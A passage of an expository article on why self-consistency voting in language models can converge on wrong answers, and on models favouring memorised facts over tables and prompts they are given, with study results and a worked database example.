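Agreement can still be a useful signal. Wang and colleagues found that it was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. This works on tasks where the answers a model's samples agree on most are usually right, which someone has to check on questions with known answers. The check need not take many samples per question. For questions with two possible answers, Liu proves that a vote over three samples will be more accurate on average than a single sample if, when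 two samples are drawn per question, exactly one is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. How often models agree on a wrong answer varies widely between tasks.

A table enters the calculation only as part of the prompt, x. If someone swaps the figures for gallium and lead, a model that uses the melting points in the workshop's table will move most of its probability from gallium to lead. A model that relies on its memory of gallium's low melting point can keep P(gallium | x) close to 1, and drawing more samples will not correct the answer.

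Even when a model reads its prompt correctly, its sampled answers can all agree and be wrong. If a program accidentally leaves out the gallium row when it writes the original table into the prompt, all 40 chains work from the same incomplete table, and a model that reads it correctly will answer tin every time. Voting on these answers doesn't involve checking the stored data for the missing row, unlike methods that run a database query for each sample and vote on the results.

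## How often do models agree on a wrong answer?

How often models agree on a wrong answer depends on the questions and on what one counts. Bahuguna (2026) reports in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that the plurality answers of two small models were wrong about two-thirds of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that on finance questions, two strong commercial models were wrong in only 6% of the cases where their answers closely agreed. Those cases still contained 60% of the models' errors, because the answers closely agreed about nine times out of ten.

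### Most questions lose while the average rises

Bahuguna sampled 64 chains of thought per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, neither of which has built-in reasoning. For each question, the study compared the accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over all 64, and counted how often the vote did worse.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
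| Average accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting did worse | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Chemistry (93 questions) | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics (86 questions) | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| Biology (19 questions) | 36.8% | 42.1% |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the losses and gains differ in size. If a single sample is right 5% of the time, voting can lower accuracy by at most 5 points, but it can add up to 60 points when a single sample is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers vary. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70. Counting the questions where accuracy falls exaggerates the total harm, since a one-point drop counts as much as a 47-point drop.

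The count is reliable for these models. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and then, before analysing the other 151, predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The Llama result is less surprising because the model barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna does not explain the high rates in chemistry, and 19 biology questions are too few for a firm comparison.

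### Choosing which questions to vote on

If a program could identify the questions where voting lowers accuracy, it could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, which raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure accuracy. A more realistic ceiling is 10 to 12 points above single-sample accuracy for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

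Without the key, a program needs some other signal, and Bahuguna first tried agreement. The program drew eight samples and returned the plurality answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as voting over 64 samples on every question, but it saved computation by averaging about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. None of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better than always voting over 64 samples.

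The rule's design probably explains part of this. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule's two branches give nearly the same result. High agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the plurality answer was right on 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half the samples agreed. Only 35 questions fell into Llama's high-agreement group, so the difference may be due to chance. Bahuguna considers agreement's failure to predict accuracy an open problem.

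The second attempt used token entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next token. The program returned the plurality of four samples if their average entropy was low, and otherwise voted over 64. On the 151 test questions it matched ordinary voting to within 0.1 points for both models, even though Bahuguna had chosen the entropy threshold on those same questions. Qwen's chains averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the surrounding prose was.

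Bahuguna therefore drew new samples from Qwen and measured the model's confidence when it gave its answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the plurality, the model typically favoured its chosen option over the next most likely one by odds of at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the chain of thought has in effect settled the answer before the model writes the letter. Across the whole benchmark, very high confidence was a little more common among right answers (82.0%) than wrong ones (76.2%). But voting compares samples for the same question, and among those Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong answers.

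### When high agreement is wrong

Bahuguna's models are small, and larger models usually give more consistent answers across repeated samples. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Fifty-three students on a graduate computer science course collected the samples, drawing 50 per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME problems. The table gives the GPQA results. Its last two rows come from one group of students, who ran the same questions with and without asking for a chain of thought.

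| Model and prompt | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no chain requested | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain requested | 59% | 28% |

The full GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, but its votes were right on 48% of questions, against 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. Across every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, higher agreement went with higher accuracy, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ranked the results perfectly by accuracy.

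The 48% error rate has several caveats. It comes from prompts that did not ask for a chain of thought, and asking mini for one made its high agreement a noticeably more reliable sign of a correct answer. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Some GPQA questions also appear to have ambiguous or wrong answer keys. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than mini, but both had 48% accuracy.

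Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models from Anthropic, sampling 10 answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova ran a larger test on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 800 questions from professional finance exams and a benchmark of financial reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, whereas self-consistency samples the same prompt repeatedly. They made three variants for each kind of change and scored how closely the answers to the original and its variants agreed, from 0 to 1.

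| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. Keeping only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain. In 77.7% of those remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so requiring perfect consistency removed few of them. The problem was greatest on FinQA, whose questions require a model to find figures in financial tables and calculate with them. On that dataset, 271 of the 327 errors had high consistency.

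### Do different models make the same errors?

A second model could expose an error that the first one repeats if the two made different mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 cases in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the two models erred independently. Some of that excess would arise because some questions are harder than others for both models.

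Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, which removes much of this effect. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 such questions, against about 5 expected by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result was 10 of 14, also about twice the chance level. These are small samples, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 of 12, was not statistically clear. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern among models that grade other models' answers. Ten of these judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and the overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges.

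*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to a question in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B repeated that error just as consistently only 9.6% of the time. The questions had free-text answers, which leave far more ways to be wrong than four-option questions do, and the test required both models to repeat the error every time. The paper gives no chance level, so 9.6% could still be more than independent errors would produce. A second model is likely to catch some repeated errors and miss others. This also limits voting across different models, which researchers have tried on legal questions.

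### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in size and training as well, so comparing the two rarely shows what the reasoning does. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the parameters. The study covers two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes and four other models, with eight samples per question on five benchmarks, for a total of 74,944.

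To measure how much wrong answers cluster, Althoubi defines a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples for one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose six of the eight samples for a question are wrong. Four of them give the same answer, and the other two each give an answer that no other sample gives. The numerator is 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 12 and the denominator is 6 × 5 = 30, so the index is 0.4. The index would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same, and 0.2 if three different wrong answers appeared twice each.

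The table gives the average index with reasoning off and then on.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

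In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. A model that reasons gets fewer questions wrong, so its remaining errors could come from a harder and different set of questions. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions with at least two errors in each mode. Nine comparisons had enough questions left, and the index was higher with reasoning on in all nine. Several of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that they all go in the same direction.

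On its own, this clustering should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the number of questions where clustering could matter. When most of a question's samples are right, the vote is right no matter how the errors are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off, compared with 13.6% with it on.

The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 for the other four. But the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, and in both groups voting removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample made. Among questions where only a minority of samples were right, voting still gave the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Clustering would produce a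 difference in this direction, but there were too few such questions to confirm it.

Althoubi proposes this clustering as the missing explanation for why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed. It can be at most part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested seven remedies that give more weight to samples that appear more certain, using signals such as token probabilities, response length and the number of hedging words. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations of remedy, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

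Weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Some signals also changed meaning depending on whether reasoning was on or off. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a higher probability on the answer tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

These results cover votes over eight samples and do not rule out every use of confidence. A 2025 method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, weights each chain by the model's confidence in it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova say it matches or beats a plain vote with fewer samples.

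### What voting gains on average

Despite these errors, voting usually helps overall. All eight of Althoubi's models improved on MATH-500, by between 0.6 and 5.0 points. On AIME, the reasoning models gained 9.2 points on average and the others 4.7. Even on GPQA Diamond, where Bahuguna found that most questions lost accuracy, the average gains were 5.3 and 3.5 points respectively. When a model was already mostly right on a question, voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

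Voting helps mainly on questions of easy or medium difficulty. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, divided Ding's questions into five groups by difficulty. On a group of GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 nano answered correctly about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 points. Voting still raised overall accuracy because easier questions outnumbered these hard ones. On Bahuguna's 151 test questions, gains and losses cancelled out, and Qwen scored 31.8% whether it used one sample or 64.

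Agreement can also reduce the number of samples that voting needs. Ding simulated a program that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early works even when the consensus is wrong, because the program only has to predict which answer the full vote would return.

### Where wrong agreement comes from

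Larger models make fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes recur across samples. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all match the model's wrong greedy answer in meaning. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

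Methods that rely on disagreement between samples cannot find self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy, one such method, groups samples by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.79 on the self-consistent errors. Adding the activations of a second model as it processed the same answer raised this to 0.87.

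Repeated errors could arise simply because a model has a stable tendency to give one particular wrong answer to a question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested how much this explains, using Ding's data, in which several students often ran the same question. For each wrong vote, they used the other runs of that question to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities, kept the simulated votes that were also wrong, and compared their average agreement with that of the real wrong votes. If the real wrong votes averaged 80% agreement and the simulated ones 72%, for instance, the tendency would account for 90% of the agreement.

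For the GPT-4.1 models, a fixed preference accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The researchers also collected new samples from five open-weight models, using the same prompt and settings throughout. In these samples, the fixed preference accounted for essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks, as expected from independent draws.

The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may come from the students' different prompts. A simulation that let the preferred wrong answer vary from run to run more than accounted for the shortfall on AIME. But nobody ran GPT-4.1 under the uniform conditions, so the data cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. Prompt wording does seem to matter. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one student's run of GPT-4.1 mini agreed on a GPQA answer, another student's run of the same question produced a different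 most common answer 17% of the time.

The simulation assumes this preference without explaining it. On multiple-choice questions, the preference is partly for certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini voted for the same answer in every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose option D less often than chance, whatever it contained. Position cannot explain the repeated errors on free-text questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases from later training, but they did not test either explanation.

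## Why do models answer from familiar associations instead of the evidence supplied?

A model answers from familiar associations when its training makes the familiar answer more probable than the one in the prompt. Researchers have tested for this error with altered passages, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. The tests show clearly what the error looks like, but because most of them used models from 2021 to 2024, they don't show how often current models make it.

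### The missing check

The central argument has four steps:

1. A model can fill in any step of a chain from the prompt or from its parametric knowledge.
2. A recalled fact reads just like a copied one. "Tin melts at 231.9 °C" is the same sentence whichever source it came from.
3. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor self-consistency compares that sentence with the source.
4. Later steps build on the sentence, so a wrong figure can pass through correct arithmetic into the answer.

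The argument shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common. Transformers can copy from the prompt through a mechanism called attention. As the model computes the next token, attention gives each earlier position a weight and passes on more information from the positions with higher weights. After "Tin melts at", a well-trained model can put most of the weight on 231.9 in the workshop's table and reproduce it, in which case the missing check does no harm.

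Small error rates add up in long chains. Suppose a model copies each figure correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. A chain that uses 10 figures then has them all right about 90% of the time, and one that uses 50 about 60% of the time. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, which can catch some errors, but the model generates that review in the same way as the original step.

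In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) turned the chains of thought of small reasoning models into graphs of how the steps depended on each other. They trained a classifier on the graphs alone. It recognised about two-thirds of the redundant steps but only 8% of the hallucinated ones, meaning those GPT-5 Mini had judged invalid. A false step can therefore appear in a chain that looks as well organised as any other. Someone reading the text has more information than this classifier, but still needs the source to tell whether a plausible figure is correct.

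### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and changed the answer in the passage. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they replaced Germany with Taiwan. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

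Researchers trained versions of T5, a Google model, to answer questions from passages, then tested them on passages altered to change the answer. A version trained on a general question set kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither the original passage nor the altered one.

To compare models, they calculated a memorisation ratio:

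M = p_original / (p_original + p_substitute),

where the two terms are the shares of questions on which the model gave the original answer and the new one. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, M is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The ratio rose as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Extra capacity seems to have strengthened recall more than reading.

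Training on altered passages nearly eliminated the problem, so it came from how these models had learned to answer rather than from a fixed limit of transformers. Checking the model's confidence helped less. When the model kept the original answer despite the altered passage, it was less confident than it had been with the unaltered passage in 62% to 76% of cases, where 50% would mean confidence gave no signal.

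Germany could be defended as the right answer, because a careful reader might take "Taiwan" for a misprint and the question did not specify that the answer should come from the passage. The test measures whether the answer follows the passage rather than whether it is true, and a model that always followed its prompt would repeat every error in it. But someone who consults a patient's record or a company's accounts usually wants the recorded value, even when it is surprising.

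Models can also make the opposite mistake of copying an answer from passages that do not support it. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely overlooked the changes and returned a plausible name from the passages. An answer copied from the source is therefore grounded only if the source supports it.

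### Guessing when there is nothing to recall

When a model has no reliable memory of a fact, it can either decline to answer or guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency to guess with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 wrongly and declines 16 has a rate of 24 out of 40, or 60%, although it answered only 24 of the 100 questions wrongly.

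*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra was also second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, so a model can know a lot and still guess often when it lacks an answer. The test's overall score penalises wrong guesses, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on it in October, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

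A low rate does not mean a model knows much, either. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' results page for *AA-Omniscience* is 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

These questions test recall, so the rates don't measure how often a model would invent a value missing from a table. The rates still make it unsafe to assume that a model won't invent one.

### Logic with familiar and unfamiliar content

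Logic puzzles can separate reasoning from recall because an argument's validity depends only on its form. For example, the argument "all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors" is invalid, since the professors who read need not be students. The same argument with "write essays" in place of "are professors" has the same flaw, but people accept it more readily because they already believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect.

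Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that several models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions or invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The models' most common mistake was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was plausible. Worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy slightly but did not remove the effect.

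The effect of content depended on the difficulty of the task. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas", models and people reliably chose "seas are smaller than puddles", and the researchers detected no significant effect of content on accuracy in this easy task. Models can therefore reason from a premise that contradicts what they learned, at least for one simple step.

In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested longer reasoning with family trees. The prompt gave facts about who was whose parent, and rules such as "if x is the sister of y and y is the mother of z, then x is the aunt of z". The model had to decide whether another statement was true. In one version, the researchers replaced words such as "sister" and "mother" with symbols such as r1 and r2, so that the model had to use the supplied rules.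 In another, they swapped the words with one another, so the rules contradicted common sense. The table gives accuracy with chain-of-thought examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words, with rules | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Familiar words, without rules | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Symbols, with rules | 53.7% | 67.6% |
| Swapped words, with rules | 48.9% | 73.4% |

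Removing the rules made almost no difference when the words were familiar, because both models had already learned what an aunt is. This does not prove that they failed to use the supplied rules. When the rules were the only guide, GPT-4's accuracy fell by more than 20 points. A conventional logic program scored 100% on the same kind of problem.

In the main experiment, chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 79.2% to 91.1% with familiar words, but left it almost unchanged with symbols (68.8% without the examples and 67.6% with them). The written steps seem to have helped GPT-4 use what it had already learned about families more than they helped it apply unfamiliar rules. Replacing people's names with codes had little effect, so the difficulty came from the unfamiliar relations rather than from unusual names.

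GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score with symbols is not a reliable guide to what a 2026 model can do. The problem may still occur in real databases, because a column headed "r2" or "STAT_CD" gives a model much less information than one headed "mother" or "status".

### Irrelevant details in arithmetic

In arithmetic word problems, the prompt contains all the evidence. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made GSM-NoOp, a set in which each problem includes a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

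In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers suggest that the models' training data included similar problems in which a phrase like the one about small kiwis called for subtraction.

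| Model | Original GSM8K | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers barely affected the strongest models, which is hard to explain if they had simply memorised the answers. Other researchers have disputed whether even the larger drops from these changes are statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that they are not under the critics' assumptions. The dispute does not cover the irrelevant details, which lowered the score of every model in the table by at least 17 points.

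A pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, because school problems rarely include irrelevant facts. That explains less well why o1-preview got another problem wrong. The problem gave current prices for some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and asked what Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291.00, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90.

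In both problems, the models copied the original figures correctly and then performed an operation that the question did not require. A program that only compared those figures with the prompt would have missed the error. A full check must also test whether each operation follows from the question.

Newer models probably do better, as o1-preview did in 2024. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's finance test included irrelevant text as one of its changes, but its overall consistency figures combine many kinds of change, so we can't tell from them how much irrelevant text still affects models.

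### Chains outside the training data

Nobody outside the large AI companies knows exactly what data their models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a problem is new to a model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on letter puzzles. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the steps before the answer.

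The models got every reasoning chain and answer right on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. In one test, the training data included three of the four possible pairs of operations but never the second operation twice in a row. When a model had to perform this missing pair, its reasoning steps were correct every time, but its final answer was correct only 0.01% of the time. It had treated the new pair like the most similar one from training.

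Another test of these small models produced the reverse. A model that had seen the operations in only one order wrote the wrong steps for the other order, but it always gave the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or removed letters to reach the familiar length. The researchers found similar trends after fine-tuning two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the puzzles.

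They also prove a bound on the error to expect when test problems differ from training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures the difference between training and test problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound guarantees a low test error when a model has learned its training problems well, n is large and Δ is small. It does not prove that a model must fail when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least B, which is true of any model, good or bad.

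The case for failure therefore rests on the experiments, which are narrow in scope. Training a model only on letter puzzles with two operations does little to make it learn a general method for combining steps, whereas commercial models are trained on vast numbers of combinations. The small models also learned the missing kind of puzzle quickly once it made up about 0.015% of their training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language and that they cannot measure Δ for commercial models.

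### Do models only match patterns?

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. Results from 2026 contradict the strong form of this claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI says the model also helped solve open problems in mathematics. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The models could not have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had proved the result before.

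Content effects are also weak evidence that models can't reason. Lampinen and colleagues found them in people, who can reason, and some models did better than most of the human participants on the hardest task. They suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and may depend on content in both people and models.

The missing-check argument applies even to models that reason well. An accountant who adds perfectly but misremembers one invoice will still get the wrong total. Better reasoning reduces errors in the steps that follow from a figure, but the model can't detect that the figure itself differs from the record unless it compares the two.

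The proofs also had a safeguard that plain chain-of-thought prompting lacks. Lean rejects a proof unless every step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. This works because a mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it. For a calculation based on a table, Lean could confirm that 29.8 is less than 231.9, but it could not verify that the workshop's table gives those figures for gallium and tin unless someone also supplied the table in a form it could check.

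## What happens when the evidence is a table or a database?

Models usually read a single value from a small table correctly, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. They make more mistakes when they must connect several tables, count, or compare rows to answer a question. Writing out steps raises accuracy on many of these questions, but it doesn't reliably make a model follow a table that contradicts familiar facts.

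### What linearisation loses

A model that reads a table as text has to work out which row and column each value belongs to. In *Beyond Linearization*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text format matters. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 answer questions from WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark built on Wikipedia tables. They then used GPT-5.3 to check the responses for structural errors, such as choosing the wrong row or attaching a value to the wrong column.

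| Format | Accuracy | Structural errors |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 74.2% | 23.1% |
| Markdown | 75.5% | 21.6% |
| LaTeX | 76.3% | 20.4% |
| HTML | 77.3% | 19.8% |
| Triples | 80.1% | 14.4% |

The error rates are close to the shares of wrong answers (24.5% for Markdown, for example), which suggests that most wrong answers came from misreading the table's structure. The method in the last row turned each cell into a triple of row, column heading and value, so that every link was explicit in the text. It also put the triples most relevant to the question first, but still scored 79.5% without that step.

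The rows of a database table have no inherent order, so shuffling them doesn't change the correct answer to a question such as which metal has the lowest melting point. But a language model reads the rows in sequence, and shuffling them can change its answer. Wang, Gan and colleagues tested this with questions that did not depend on order. RoT, a prompting method that has the model reason through a table row by row, lost 4.1% of its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions when they shuffled the rows, and 6.2% when they shuffled the columns too. On TabFact, a set of true-or-false statements about tables, it lost only about 1%.

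RoT was less accurate on longer tables. It answered 80.6% of questions correctly when the table had fewer than 1,000 tokens, 71.4% between 1,000 and 4,000, and 54.3% above 4,000, although the last group had only 81 questions. This may be partly because models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input.

Databases connect tables with keys, which are values that identify rows. If a club has the key 4, every player row with a club_id of 4 refers to that club, and the database matches those rows to the club exactly. When a model is given the tables as text, a 4 could also be a shirt number or a goal count, so the model has to use the headings to work out which 4s refer to the club.

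A database also counts and adds exactly, whereas a model has to find every relevant row and keep track of the total. In an example from *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a model using chain of thought was asked in which year the fencer Áron Szilágyi won the most gold medals. It chose 2020, when he won an Olympic title. The table shows two gold medals in 2022, one under World Championships and one under European Championships. The addition was easy, but the model had to notice that two distant rows shared a year. A database query that counted the medals by year returned 2022.

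### An invented example with three tables

The following data is invented, apart from the names of the countries and Norway's capital. It is already in the form in which a model might receive it:

```
players: player_id | name | club_id ; 12 | Davi Orrel | 4 ; 13 | Marek Tolvan | 6
clubs: club_id | club | country_id ; 4 | Vale Norte | 21 ; 6 | Lindhavn | 22
countries: country_id | country | capital ; 21 | Portugal | Porto ; 22 | Norway | Oslo
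```

Portugal's real capital is Lisbon, but someone might enter Porto to test a program or to simulate a country that has moved its government. The question is: "According to the tables, what is the capital of the country where Davi Orrel's club plays?" A model could write this chain:

1. Davi Orrel has club_id 4.
2. Club 4 is Vale Norte, which has country_id 21.
3. Country 21 is Portugal.
4. The capital of Portugal is Lisbon.

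The first three steps come from the tables and are correct. The model could have found the capital in Portugal's row, but it recalled the familiar one instead.

Sampling the question five times might produce these final steps:

| Sample | Final step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country 21 is Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon. | Lisbon |
| 2 | The club plays in Portugal, so the capital is Lisbon. | Lisbon |
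| 3 | Portugal has its capital at Lisbon. | Lisbon |
| 4 | The country is Portugal, and its capital city is Lisbon. | Lisbon |
| 5 | Vale Norte is in Portugal, and Lisbon is the capital there. | Lisbon |

If a model recalls Lisbon in every chain instead of reading Porto from the table, self-consistency returns Lisbon with 100% agreement. If it recalls Lisbon in 90% of its chains and reads Porto in the other 10%, all five of five samples will give Lisbon 59% of the time, and a majority will give it 99% of the time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this kind of result "a confident shared error".

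A query for the same information, in the database language SQL, would be:

```sql
SELECT countries.capital
FROM players
JOIN clubs ON players.club_id = clubs.club_id
JOIN countries ON clubs.country_id = countries.country_id
WHERE players.name = 'Davi Orrel';
```

The database matches 4 with 4 and 21 with 21, then returns Porto. If someone changes that cell to Faro, the same query returns Faro. As long as the query joins the right columns, the answer depends entirely on the stored values.

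### How often do models follow altered tables?

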